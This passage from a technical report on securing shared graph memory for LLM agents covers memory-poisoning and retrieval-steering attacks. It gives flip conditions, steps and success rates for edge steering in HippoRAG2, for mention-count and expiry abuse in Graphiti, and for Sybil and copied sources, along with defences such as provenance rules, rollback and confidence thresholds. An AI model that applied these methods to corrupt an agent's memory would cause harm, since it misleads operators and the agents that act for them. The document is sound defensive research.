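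These checks don't address the problem F poses. The executor's command might be to restore a service from snapshot 114. The service and the snapshot number both come from trusted records, and F only causes the test to be left out, so a check of the command's values would find nothing wrong. Louck and Xu et al. both count an attack as successful when an unauthorised action takes place, so their results don't cover an authorised action with a safeguard left out.

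The team could refuse every sensitive action while an untrusted entry is in the planner's context, but that would stop a lot of ordinary work. Ouyang and Hou tried such a rule on 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted content, and it blocked all of them. Checking individual values instead let nine go ahead. A narrower rule might suit procedures better. It would let an entry waive a required step only if the entry's origin ranks at least as high as that of the entry that requires the step. F is external and T comes from the runbook, so the test would stay in the plan. No one has published a test of this rule.

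Both studies also leave out memory shared by several agents. MAP-Graph is the closest design to the team's situation. According to Fei and colleagues, it keeps a provenance graph over a shared memory and uses each entry's ancestry to control retrieval and actions. In their own work, Fei and colleagues show that record checks fail against an attacker whose edges only change which genuine records an agent receives.

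### Withdrawing what came from a bad source

Once someone discovers that the outside page is false, the same records show what else to remove. Starting from the bad source, the team follows the derivation links forward and collects every entry they lead to. Suppose the page has been in use for a month:

| Affected item | Derived from | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The reading agent's note | The outside page | Deletes it |
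| F | The note | Deletes it |
| A short restore guide | T and F | Withdraws it and rewrites it from T |
| Tonight's restore plan | The restore guide | Cancels it and plans again |
| Monday's restore, without a test | A plan based on F | Checks the restored data |
| A lesson that checking the label was enough | Monday's restore | Withdraws it |

T stays because its only parent is the runbook. The lesson must be removed even though Monday's restore worked, or it would support the same mistake later. *MemTX* (2026) automates a similar process, handling each item according to its type. It revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from good sources, and reverses actions where possible. It can only log actions it can't reverse, such as a refund already sent.

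The best starting point for a cleanup depends on how the bad data got in. If a page fooled the reading agent, removing everything the agent ever wrote would discard many good notes, so the team should start with that page and then look at other pages from the same site. If someone stole the agent's key, everything signed with it since the theft is suspect.

The order of repair also matters. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first takes all the affected entries out of use, then rebuilds those it can, and returns an entry only when it and any rebuilt entries it depends on have passed their checks. Without the first step, agents could keep using the bad entries throughout the repair. When Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems on ordinary deletions, corrections and tool changes rather than attacks, 70% to 94% of the affected entries were still available to agents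 afterwards. Zep/Graphiti did best, but still left at least 69.8% available.

The new method left none of the affected entries in use, which its design guarantees when every derivation link is recorded. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One lost link can hide everything further down the chain. *Always-On Agents* points out that systems that condense their memories into summaries may already have destroyed the links needed for a later deletion. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore defines a complete rollback only in terms of the affected entries that someone has found. Even if the team's search finds nothing, there could still be a copy of F whose parent nobody recorded.

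Recording too many parents makes deletion remove too much. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that records everything in the writing model's context as a parent of the memory it writes. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked on four turns at a time. The operations team could limit losses in a similar way by extracting edges from one page or runbook section at a time.

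Some entries mix true and false content so closely that no automatic rule can separate them. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 poisoned entries in a text memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 out of 1 for removing the poison, keeping useful entries and preventing the poison from returning. None of the methods could remove false instructions from trusted entries without destroying the true content, so *memorywire* sets those entries aside for a person to review. Separation is easier in a graph because each triple holds a single claim, so the team can delete F without touching T. However, the written conditions on a procedural edge can still combine a correct rule with a false exception, which a person would have to separate.

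## Edges that change which true records an agent reads

Checking where each record came from can expose F but not an attack that adds no records. Suppose the operations team's graph contains two genuine passages. One is the runbook's section on restoring a live service, which requires a tested backup. The other is a guide to rebuilding disposable test servers, which don't need one. The planner receives the five passages that rank highest for its query. An attacker who can write edges links "restore service" to the test-server guide. The guide moves into the top five and pushes out the runbook section. The team's engineers wrote everything the planner reads, every signature is valid, and the planner never sees the new edge.

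Fei and colleagues use the term "selection steering" for using edges to change which true records an agent reads. Their attacker has legitimate write access to a shared memory. Even a complete record of who wrote each edge doesn't help if the system checks it only for passages it has already selected.

### How the walk ranks passages

Most of the experiments used HippoRAG2. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu et al., 2025) describes its graph, in which every passage is a node linked to the phrases a model extracted from it. Other edges join phrases that appear in the same triple or mean nearly the same thing. For each query, the system finds the most similar triples, has a language model discard the irrelevant ones, and uses phrases from the rest as starting points, or seeds. Passages also get a starting weight based on how well their text matches the query.

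The system then ranks the passages with an algorithm called Personalized PageRank. Imagine a walker who starts at a seed and keeps following random edges, choosing heavier ones more often. At each step there is a fixed chance, α, that the walker jumps back to a starting point. A node's score is the long-run chance of finding the walker there, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains. Google developed the original PageRank to rank web pages, and *HippoRAG* (2024) applied the personalized version to memory for language models. It can find a passage that shares no words with the query but lies close to several seeds. In symbols, the scores π satisfy

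π = α*r* + (1 − α)*P*ᵀπ

where *r* gives each node's share of the restarts and *P* gives the chance of moving from one node to another. HippoRAG2 sets α to 0.5. The scores always add up to 1, so one node can gain only what others lose.

### The flip condition

A new edge from a seed *s* to a passage *w* diverts some of the walker's traffic to *w*. If the seed's existing edges have a total weight of str(*s*) and the new edge has weight *W*, the new edge takes a share *W*/(*W* + str(*s*)) of the departures from *s*. Adding up the seeds gives the score that *w* gains, to a close approximation:

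κ = (1 − α) Σₛ π(*s*) × *W* / (*W* + str(*s*))

To enter the top *k*, *w* has to overtake the weakest selected passage, whose score is *m*ₖ. The selection therefore flips when

κ > *m*ₖ − π(*w*)

The right-hand side is the gap at the cut-off. Fei and colleagues work through a question with five seeds. Four have a score of about 0.001 and edges with a total weight of 3. The fifth is a hub with a score of 0.012 and a total weight of 20. The attacker adds one edge of weight 1 from each seed to a wrong passage:

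κ = ½ × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21) ≈ 0.00079

The gap is 0.00076, so the formula predicts a flip. In the test, the wrong passage did enter the top five, ranking fifth. The hub's score is twelve times that of any other seed, but the hub supplies only about a third of κ because its new edge is one of many.

Heavier edges capture more, up to a limit of (1 − α) Σₛ π(*s*). In the example, the limit is 0.008, about ten times the gap. The limit and the gap depend only on the original graph, so a team can calculate before any attack which queries an attacker could flip. The operations team could start with the queries that lead to restores and other dangerous procedures.

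### How often selections flip

The first tests used four graphs built from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar question set, 2WikiMultihopQA. For each query, the attacker chose the first wrong passage that shared a word with the question. The attacker then added five edges leading to it from the seeds, and a sixth, with half the weight, joining an entity in the correct passage to one in the wrong passage. With a weight of 1 on each of the five main edges, the wrong passage entered the top five for 32% to 50% of the queries that HippoRAG2 answered through its graph. With HippoRAG2's default models, the rate was 23%. At a weight of 120, the rate was at least 88% in every setting.

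These rates leave out the 25% to 36% of queries for which HippoRAG2 found no seeds and fell back on ordinary embedding search, which the new edges did not affect.

The formula predicted the flips well. Only 2% of selections flipped when κ was less than a quarter of the gap, and nearly all did when κ was at least as large as the gap. For a stricter test, Fei and colleagues built a fifth graph and recorded their predictions for 732 queries before attacking it.

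| Weight of each main edge | Predicted flips | Measured flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 84.7% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 94.4% |

The ratio of κ to the gap ranked the queries with an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen flipped query had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen unflipped one 99% of the time. The predictions are slightly low because the formula ignores walkers that return to the wrong passage through the new edges.

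An attacker may be able to create edges without permission to write them. The paper's November revision found that people who can only add text can steer HippoRAG2 without their text appearing in the results, reversing the conclusion of the first version, from June 2026. The attacker added one short passage about each seed, and HippoRAG2's extraction model turned these passages into edges. On 36.5% of 200 test queries, this changed which passages the agent received, without any of the attacker's passages appearing among them. Similar passages about unrelated entities changed nothing.

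### How often a flip does harm

A flip usually does no harm, because the correct passage often stays in the results. In the worked example, it remained in first place. When the agent had to send money in a simulated ledger, the attack misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that the agent would otherwise have got right, and a check on the retrieved records approved all 22. With a compromised agent writing to a shared memory, 14 of 132 transfers went wrong. The text-only attack made 8 of 140 correct answers wrong. The type of question also matters, since the same kind of attack made about 3% of correct answers wrong on HotpotQA and 20% on MuSiQue.

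None of these experiments used a graph of procedures, where losing one passage could do more harm.

### Repeated and expired facts in Graphiti

Graphiti, Zep's graph engine, gives a writer two other ways to hide a true fact. Fei and colleagues tested both on LoCoMo, a set of long two-person conversations, with one speaker as the attacker and the other as the victim.

Graphiti can rank facts by how many stored messages or documents mention them. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way to make frequently mentioned information easier to find. The attacker resubmitted exact copies of the victim's facts, typically five per question. Graphiti merged each copy into the original and added one to its count, which raised those facts above the one that answered the question. On the 162 of 430 questions where ten resubmissions were enough to do this, the correct fact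 left the top ten 83% of the time. The agent had answered 66 of these questions correctly before the attack. The attack gave it no new facts, but 70% of those answers became wrong, compared with 2% after harmless additions.

Ranking by mentions is optional. Zep's *Searching the Graph* describes a default ranking that combines a fact's positions in a similarity search and a keyword search. To rank by mentions, an application must also list the messages or documents whose mentions count, so it could leave out those from untrusted writers.

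The second method uses expiry. When a new fact arrives, Graphiti uses a language model to compare it with related facts already in the graph. If they conflict, Graphiti always gives priority to the newer information, keeping the old fact but marking it as no longer valid. It does not record whose message caused the change. In the tests, one contradicting message expired the victim's correct fact in 158 of 187 cases, while an unrelated message never did. An agent that searched only valid facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with 5% after an unrelated message.

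These errors occurred even though a record check removed every fact the attacker had contributed to. Removing the contradicting fact did not restore the fact it had caused to expire. Fei and colleagues also tried A-MemGuard, a published defence that looks for disagreement among retrieved memories. It prevented none of the 42 wrong answers and spoiled 9 of the 42 answers when there was no attack.

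For the operations team, F might cause T to expire. Even if the planner then refused to read F because of its origin, it could still leave out the backup test, since T would no longer be among the valid facts.

An application can avoid this by searching expired facts too, but it may then retrieve outdated information. Murshed (2026) found in *StaleBench* that Graphiti's default search ignores expiry marks. In tests on 468 facts that had changed over time, a similarity search over a store that kept every version ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Many teams will therefore have a good reason to exclude expired facts, which is the setting the attack exploits.

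### Why discarding records near suspicious edges backfires

A defender might discard any selected record close to a suspicious edge. Fei and colleagues tested this with HippoRAG2 on the LoCoMo conversations and gave the filter the exact edges the attacker had added. Without a defence, a correct record stayed in the top five on 50% of attacked questions. A filter that reached two steps from each suspicious edge reduced this to 17%, and one that reached three steps reduced it to 0.3%.

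The filter does this badly because the attacker chooses both ends of the edge. One end is a seed of the victim's query, and the records attached to that seed are the most likely to contain the answer. In the restore example, the suspicious edge starts at "restore service", so the filter would discard the runbook section along with the test-server guide.

A one-step filter discarded only the records at the ends of the suspicious edges and kept a correct record 54% of the time. But it had no effect when the attacker pointed the edges at entities instead of records. The two-step filter also lowered the accuracy of the agent's answers by 17.7 points, while the attack alone lowered it by 2.4.

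Zep's *Memory security best practices* recommends filtering by source during the search rather than afterward, because unwanted records can displace good ones from the results before the application removes them. Such a filter probably would not restore a fact that an excluded source had already caused to expire, because Graphiti stores the expiry on the fact itself.

### The own-records rule

A better defence acts before the ranking. Deleting the attacker's edges and running the search again kept a correct record on 59% of attacked questions, but this requires knowing which edges are malicious. Fei and colleagues propose the own-records rule, which requires knowing only who wrote each edge. When selecting records for one party, the selector counts another party's edge only if that other party wrote at least one of the two records it connects. The graph keeps every record and edge.

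In the restore example, the planner's search ignores the attacker's edge from "restore service" to the engineers' guide. It still uses an edge from the attacker's own note to "restore service", so the planner can find the note if it is useful. The attacker can then influence the planner only through the attacker's own records, which a check on origins can identify.

The rule also covers the starting weights. Another party's passage keeps the weight it gets from matching the query but cannot pass it on to its neighbours. That party's passages also cannot dilute the weight that the seeds give to the victim's own passages. When a text-only attacker wrote 20 passages per seed, filtering edges without these limits raised the share of queries with a hidden change from 26.5% to 62%. The full rule lowered it to 8%.

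The table compares the defences on 694 LoCoMo questions, with recall measured on the top five records. The attack column gives the share of questions for which a correct record stayed in the top five when the attacker used edges of weight 120.

| Defence | Recall without an attack | Correct record kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Block the other writer | 21.5% | 31.7% |
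| Remove all the other writer's edges | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Discard records within two steps | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

For the discarding filter, the recall figure assumes that all the other writer's edges look suspicious.

Blocking the other writer lowers recall by 17.9 points on these conversations, while the rule lowers it by essentially nothing. When two writers shared the passages of HotpotQA or MuSiQue, the rule lowered recall by 3.2 points in the worst arrangement, because some useful routes ran over the other writer's edges. The rule's extra computation added 1.9% to 3.2% to the time per query.

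The same principle works for Graphiti's counts and expiry marks. A mention counts only if the victim or the fact's writer made it, and an expiry counts only if one of them caused it. With this change, each of the two Graphiti attacks spoiled only one answer. But a correct update from anyone else no longer retires an old fact either. The planner can make an exception for writers it trusts, such as an agent that maintains the shared memory.

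### What the rule guarantees

For PageRank, Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the scores of other people's records. Let *A* be the attacker's records that touch an edge the attacker added or changed, and let ω and ω′ be the scores before and after the attack, leaving out walks that start at the attacker's own records. If the starting weights elsewhere stay the same, then over the records of everyone else

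‖ω′ − ω‖₁ ≤ (2/α) × (ω(*A*) + ω′(*A*))

The left side is the total change in the other records' scores. With α at 0.5, it is at most four times the combined score of the attacker's records before and after. The attacker can therefore change other records' scores a lot only if its own records score highly, which makes its records more likely to appear in the results.

The guarantee is weaker when scores at the cut-off are close together. If the gap there is *g*, the proof rules out a hidden change only while the attacker's combined score stays below α*g*/2. For a gap of 0.00076, this limit is 0.00019. But in the tests with this measure, attackers achieved at most about a tenth of the change that the limit allows. The evidence for community summaries and mention counts is experimental, with no proof.

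Fei and colleagues also prove that if a filter judges each edge only by who wrote it and which of its ends are that writer's records, it cannot keep more edges and still prevent steering.

### What an attacker who knows the rule can still do

An attacker can attach many of their own records to a query's seeds, the nodes where the graph search starts. A random walk that enters one of these records can only go back to a seed, so it less often reaches the passages that would have answered the query. Fei and colleagues call this silencing. The attacker can push the correct passage out of the results but can't choose what replaces it.

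On the LoCoMo conversations, unlimited silencing would remove the correct record from the top five results on 9.7% of questions. This took thousands of records, more than the whole conversation contained. On about three quarters of these questions, the results also included something the attacker had written, so the loss left no visible sign on only 2.4% of all questions. A stronger attacker, who chose the best places to attach up to 1,024 records separately for each question, raised these hidden losses to at most 9.5%.

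Any filter that leaves the other writer's records fully reachable allows some silencing. Limiting the total weight that one writer can attach to a seed would reduce it, but would also lower recall somewhat. The rule's limit also applies to each writer separately, so an attacker with several accounts can do more.

The operations team would have to decide who counts as a writer. If the planner trusts the reading agent completely, and the graph lists that agent as the writer of everything it copies from the web, the rule gives no protection against an outside page. The graph should therefore list the writer of the source text as the writer of each edge, which requires keeping a record of the source when text is summarised. The rule also does not block false content, so the planner could still retrieve F and would need to judge it by its origin.

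### Which selectors are exposed

Edges can steer a selector under either of two conditions. The first is that added edges, or a limit on how many candidates the system considers, can change which records are candidates. The second is that the part of a record's score that comes from the graph can keep growing as someone adds edges. Fei and colleagues checked the code of ten selectors for both conditions and then tested them.

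| System | Selector | Exposed? | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Personalized PageRank | Yes | Six light edges flipped 32% to 50% of graph-answered queries |
| HippoRAG2 | Embedding search when there are no seeds | No | No change |
| Graphiti | Number of mentions | Yes | The correct fact left the top ten on 83% of vulnerable questions |
| Graphiti | Distance from the user's node | No | None of 430 selections changed |
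| Graphiti | Similarity and keyword search (the default) | No | None of 135 selections changed |
| GraphRAG | Global search | Yes | At least 94% of entities changed cluster once the attacker had added enough edges |
| GraphRAG | Local search | Yes | One added relation brought in a wrong text on 63% of queries |
| Mem0 | Graph relations | Yes | 100 added relations removed the correct one from the candidates on 50% of queries |
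| Mem0 | Similarity search | No | No change |
| LightRAG | Passages found through entities | No | None of 36 selections changed |

Graphiti's distance ranking resists the attack even though it uses the graph. Text search alone chooses the candidates, and nearly all of them already receive the fixed maximum bonus for being near the user, so extra edges can't raise their bonus. In general, a bonus of at most *g*ₘₐₓ can change the top *k* only if *g*ₘₐₓ is at least as large as the gap in text scores at the cut-off.

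GraphRAG's global search is vulnerable because it relies on summaries of entity clusters, and new edges can move an entity from one cluster to another. The Leiden algorithm forms these clusters so that each has more internal edges than chance would produce. The median number of new edges needed to move an entity was at most two, and ordinary conversation can add them. In a test that applied Leiden to Graphiti's facts, one speaker remarked, "Apparently Prius and cabin go hand in hand now." Graphiti turned this into an edge, which moved the Prius from a cluster of 60 entities to one of three, and the system then used the wrong summary for the other speaker's question about the car.

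Three such messages moved half of the targets. They did not measurably lower answer accuracy, but the agent answered only 10.7% of these questions correctly to begin with, so the test could hardly have shown any harm.

Replacing an exposed selector with plain embedding search also has drawbacks. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that HippoRAG2 scored an average of 7 points higher than standard RAG on questions that link several facts. In Liang and colleagues' tests, plain retrieval was more vulnerable to planted passages than graph-based retrieval.

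None of the ten selectors was built for procedures. In Lu and colleagues' procedural system, the advising model would directly read an attacker's edge near the agent's current step, and a check on the edge's origin might catch it.

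## Admitting outside knowledge at low confidence

The own-records rule leaves F in the graph, so the planner can still read there that a snapshot label replaces the backup test. Low-confidence ingestion is a compromise between trusting outside material such as F and refusing it. The system stores a confidence with every entry, a number from 0 to 1 that says how far agents should rely on it, and outside entries start low. The procedure has four steps:

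1. The platform sets a starting confidence according to the source, for example 0.9 for the runbook and 0.2 for an unknown web page.
2. The planner may not base a plan on an entry below a threshold, here 0.5.
3. Only independent confirmation raises an entry's confidence.
4. Riskier actions require a higher threshold.

The third step is easiest to follow in odds, meaning confidence divided by one minus confidence. F enters at confidence 0.2, so its odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose each independent confirmation comes from a source that is three times as likely to state the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Each confirmation then triples the odds, so after *n* confirmations they are 0.25 × 3ⁿ.

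| Independent confirmations | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.87 |

F stays below the planning threshold after one confirmation and passes it after a second. If the team set a threshold of 0.8 for live services, F would need three confirmations. These numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to estimate them from how often each kind of source had been right before. In this example, if the system counted every page separately, the attacker could raise F to 0.69 by posting the same text at two more addresses. So copies of the original page must add nothing, and two confirming pages that copy each other must count as one.

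A program outside the language model should enforce the threshold, because showing the planner a low confidence score may not be enough. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory systems turn hedged remarks into confident statements when they condense conversations, and that agents then follow the confident wording regardless of its source. The tests included agents that approved budgets and granted access. Adding a note about uncertainty did not stop the harmful decisions.

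### Why wording cannot set the starting confidence

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a memory called Nous that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as which database a project uses. Each new statement arrives with a reliability *r*, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

*p*′(*v*) = *L*(*v*) *p*(*v*) / Σᵤ *L*(*u*) *p*(*u*)

Here *L*(*v*) is *r* for the value the statement supports, and (1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1) for each of the other *n* − 1 values. With two possible values, a statement multiplies the odds of its value by *r*/(1 − *r*). A reliability of 0.75 triples the odds, 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and anything lower reduces them.

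Singh first had a model estimate *r* from the wording, giving "I think" a low score and "confirmed" a high one. In 48 invented scenarios with changing or conflicting statements, Nous always identified the current value. Keeping only the latest statement scored 67%, and a language model that read every statement scored 90%. Nous was wrong in all 12 further scenarios where the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant.

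An attacker can produce that situation on purpose. False claims written in an authoritative style, such as a "confirmed" move to a different database, received an average reliability score of 0.96, while hedged versions received 0.25. At 0.96, a single statement multiplies the odds by 24. Singh wrote both the false claims and the scoring method, so the test shows that an attacker can forge this signal. It doesn't show how often such claims would get past a deployed filter.

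Singh's remedy is to cap the reliability by the source:

*r* = min(provenance, content)

If F's web page has a provenance score of 0.2 and its confident wording scores 0.96, F gets 0.2. Hesitant wording can still lower the score of a trusted source. Singh then simulated an attacker who repeats a false value through a channel with a score of 0.2, after four trusted statements have established the true one. The table shows the attack success rate, which is how often the memory's belief changed.

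| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest statement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of statements | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The flood fails because, at a reliability of 0.2, each repetition multiplies the odds of the false value by 0.25. Singh found that the defence holds against any number of repetitions up to a channel score of 0.5, and fails above about 0.55. The 0.5 limit applies when there are two possible values. With three, the same formula gives a break-even point of one third, so a false value from a channel scored at 0.4 could win by repetition. Counting repeats from the same channel only once avoids this problem.

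Singh also notes that the experimenter assigned every channel the right score, and that the tests were simulations plus a small coding assistant. When the false claim came through a trusted tool, a form of provenance laundering, the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. Tracking the claim's origin would prevent this, but Singh modelled such tracking without building it. The Bayesian update also had no useful advantage over keeping the latest value on part of LoCoMo, the set of long conversations. It helps when sources of different reliability disagree, as the runbook and the outside page do.

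### Why a ranking penalty fails

A selector could admit outside entries but rank them lower. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source agent memory from Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers in long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges stating a wrong answer, for example that the user has 15 playlists instead of 20. These 360 false memories contained no instructions or triggers and made up about 1.2% of the store, but they reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%.

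Aegis screens every entry before storing it. The screening caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate test, but it accepted all 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter would not have helped much, since nothing in the wording distinguishes a wrong number of playlists from the right one. A filter that compares new entries with the graph could do more against F, because F conflicts with T, the runbook's rule that a restore requires a tested backup.

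That left the ranking to stop the attack. Aegis adds up several terms, of which two matter here:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + other terms

Trust is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks an entry from the user's own conversations only when its similarity to the query is more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ/*w*ₛ higher.

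| Setting | *w*ₛ | *w*ₜ | Similarity advantage needed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ranking off | – | – | – | 30.0% |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Raised | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. This advantage overcame the default setting, which had no measurable effect, but not the raised setting.

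The raised setting works by excluding almost everything untrusted. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so once the store contains a trusted entry with a similarity above about 0.46, no untrusted entry can outrank it. A long history on related topics nearly always contains such an entry. To measure the lost accuracy, Karunanidhi removed the attack and marked the genuine evidence as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 86% with the trust ranking off to 4% with the raised setting, and the selector found none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The agent did at least state that it did not know in 96% of its answers.

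In another test, Karunanidhi kept the attack in place and marked 19% of the store as untrusted, choosing only harmless material that no answer depended on. The raised setting increased accuracy from 32% to 70%. Part of that gain came from removing distractions, so the figure is a best case.

Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of penalty has no usable setting. Only two settings were tested, and one between them might have done better against this attack, but the broader argument is still persuasive. An attacker can raise a false entry's similarity by about as much as genuine entries differ from one another, so a penalty large enough to stop the false entry will also bury true ones. These false memories came from a single attempt with no tuning, so a more determined attacker could probably gain more than 0.32.

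Karunanidhi proposes reserving places in the results instead, but does not build or test this. For example, the selector could give four of the planner's five places to trusted entries and one to outside entries. Outside entries could not take more than their share, however similar they were to the query, and trusted entries could not push them out completely.

F might well win the outside place, so the team would still need the planning threshold. The threshold should limit what the planner may do with F but leave F searchable. Hiding low-confidence entries from every search would repeat the mistake of the raised setting, and nobody would look for evidence to confirm them.

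### What counts as independent

Louck treats two sources as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and do not draw on the same upstream data. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to web sources by tracing each one's support for a claim back to its "evidence root". Two articles based on the same press release share a root and count only once, while two separate measurements each count.

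Many sources fall between copies and fully independent witnesses. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula for *k* sources whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and correlated by ρ. Together they are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Pure copies have a ρ of 1 and are worth one source however many there are. With ρ at 0.8, even an unlimited number are worth only 1.25. Applied to F as a rough guide, this gives odds of 0.25 × 3^1.25 ≈ 0.99, so no number of such sources would quite bring F to the threshold of 0.5.

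The same formula applies to a team's own agents. If all three agents read the same outside page, their notes are not three independent confirmations. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a real agent that extracted information from documents. When a system treated reports on the same source as independent, its stated margins of error contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32. With independent sources, this problem disappeared. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that agents can share errors through a common model family or tool.

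Counting each source once is exact when its reports are pure copies, but it discards evidence when they add something new. Shao and colleagues gave models small puzzles in which two sources made three reports each. In one set of 744 puzzles, the errors in each source's reports were independent of one another. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so every time, and their answers were further from the correct probability than without the instruction. For a shared graph, undercounting evidence is usually the safer mistake, because it delays a true entry instead of admitting a false one.

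### How well systems recognise copies

Language models often treat copies of a claim as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on news reports containing false claims about invented people, so the models had no other information about them. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report.

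Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies, but it accepted every false claim that appeared in three different wordings. After one report without a note, it accepted 64% of the false claims. When three identical reports carried a note that they came from one wire story, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

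Software can do the counting before the model reads anything. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes grouping records by source so that repeats add no weight, whichever model reads them. Metales and colleagues tested a version of this in a simulated news stream, showing models only one report from each group of detected copies. The models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims.

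This works only if the system recognises the copies. A detector based on shared phrases found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues also compared names, dates and figures, and flagged a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these were new. This caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. It caught 74% of phi4's rewrites with invented details, but only 17% of pairs in which different outlets had written their own stories from the same source.

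A simple rule that accepts any claim with two separate sources accepted 57% of the copied false claims. Each false claim had one original and ten copies, and if the detector missed even one copy, that copy looked like a second source. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, which matches the observed rate. An attacker can raise this chance by sending more copies.

### Fake sources and voting

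An attacker could also avoid copying by using three websites with different registered owners, each describing F in different words and with different invented test results. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, two outlets that coordinated on a false claim without copying each other defeated the two-source rule every time, and removing copies had no effect.

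Louck's rule that only trusted sources can confirm a value would stop this, because outside pages could not confirm one another, no matter how many there were. F would need support from, for example, the storage vendor's authenticated documentation and the team's own test system. The attacker would have to compromise both, which is much harder than registering websites.

Another approach is to let sources check one another and learn which are reliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, built SecureCollaRAG for this purpose. For each query, it collects documents from several sources and links similar ones in a temporary graph. A neural network trained on honest and poisoned documents gives each a credibility score, and a language model checks the uncertain ones against common sense. Only documents with high enough scores reach the model that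 answers. After each round, the system updates every source's reliability:

new reliability = β × old reliability + (1 − β) × average score of its documents

where β, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly a reputation changes.

When a single malicious source supplied the documents, the PoisonedRAG attack made 97% of DeepSeek-V3's answers on medical notes wrong. Adding honest sources lowered this to 79%, and SecureCollaRAG lowered it to 5%. Across four datasets, three models and three attacks, the error rate with SecureCollaRAG ranged from 0.2% to 27%. A simpler filter based on keyword density did better than SecureCollaRAG in 4 of the 36 comparisons.

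The reputation system worked least well against an attack that made small changes to genuine documents. Under this attack, malicious sources kept reliability scores of 0.25 to 0.29, while honest sources scored about 0.8. Malicious sources using cruder attacks scored less than 0.02.

SecureCollaRAG assumes that fewer than half of the sources are malicious and that the malicious ones do not coordinate. One person with many websites could break both assumptions, so the method suits a fixed group of known institutions better than the open web. Its formal guarantee also assumes that honest and malicious documents form separate groups, though separating them is much of what the defence has to achieve. Wang and colleagues tested the method on text documents, not on a stored knowledge graph.

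### More evidence for riskier actions

The right confidence threshold depends on what an agent is about to do. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends that agents decide whether to trust a memory when they are about to use it, and treat it as a hypothesis until they have checked it. The planner might mention F in a summary at a confidence of 0.2 but need much higher confidence before it restores a live service.

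Louck suggests two independent trusted sources for routine, reversible actions, three or more for irreversible or far-reaching ones, and the user's approval for the most serious. In a small test, requiring more sources made more legitimate actions wait for a person. None of the 18 attacks succeeded at any setting.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a related proposal from the security company Forcepoint. The proposal would give extra weight to memories about payments, network settings and security contacts, and hold any new entry that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it. F contradicts T, so an engineer would have to confirm F before the planner could use it.

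The team would have to judge an entry's risk by what happens if it is false. If F is wrong, the team could overwrite live data with a broken backup, so F belongs in the high-risk class even though it looks like a minor note about labels and restoring a service is routine.

### Whether such a system can still learn

The main objection is that a system which distrusts new information cannot correct itself. Suppose the storage vendor announces on its website that the runbook's restore command now damages certain databases. The notice is true and urgent, but it enters the graph at a confidence of 0.2 and has no second source yet, so the planner keeps using the old command.

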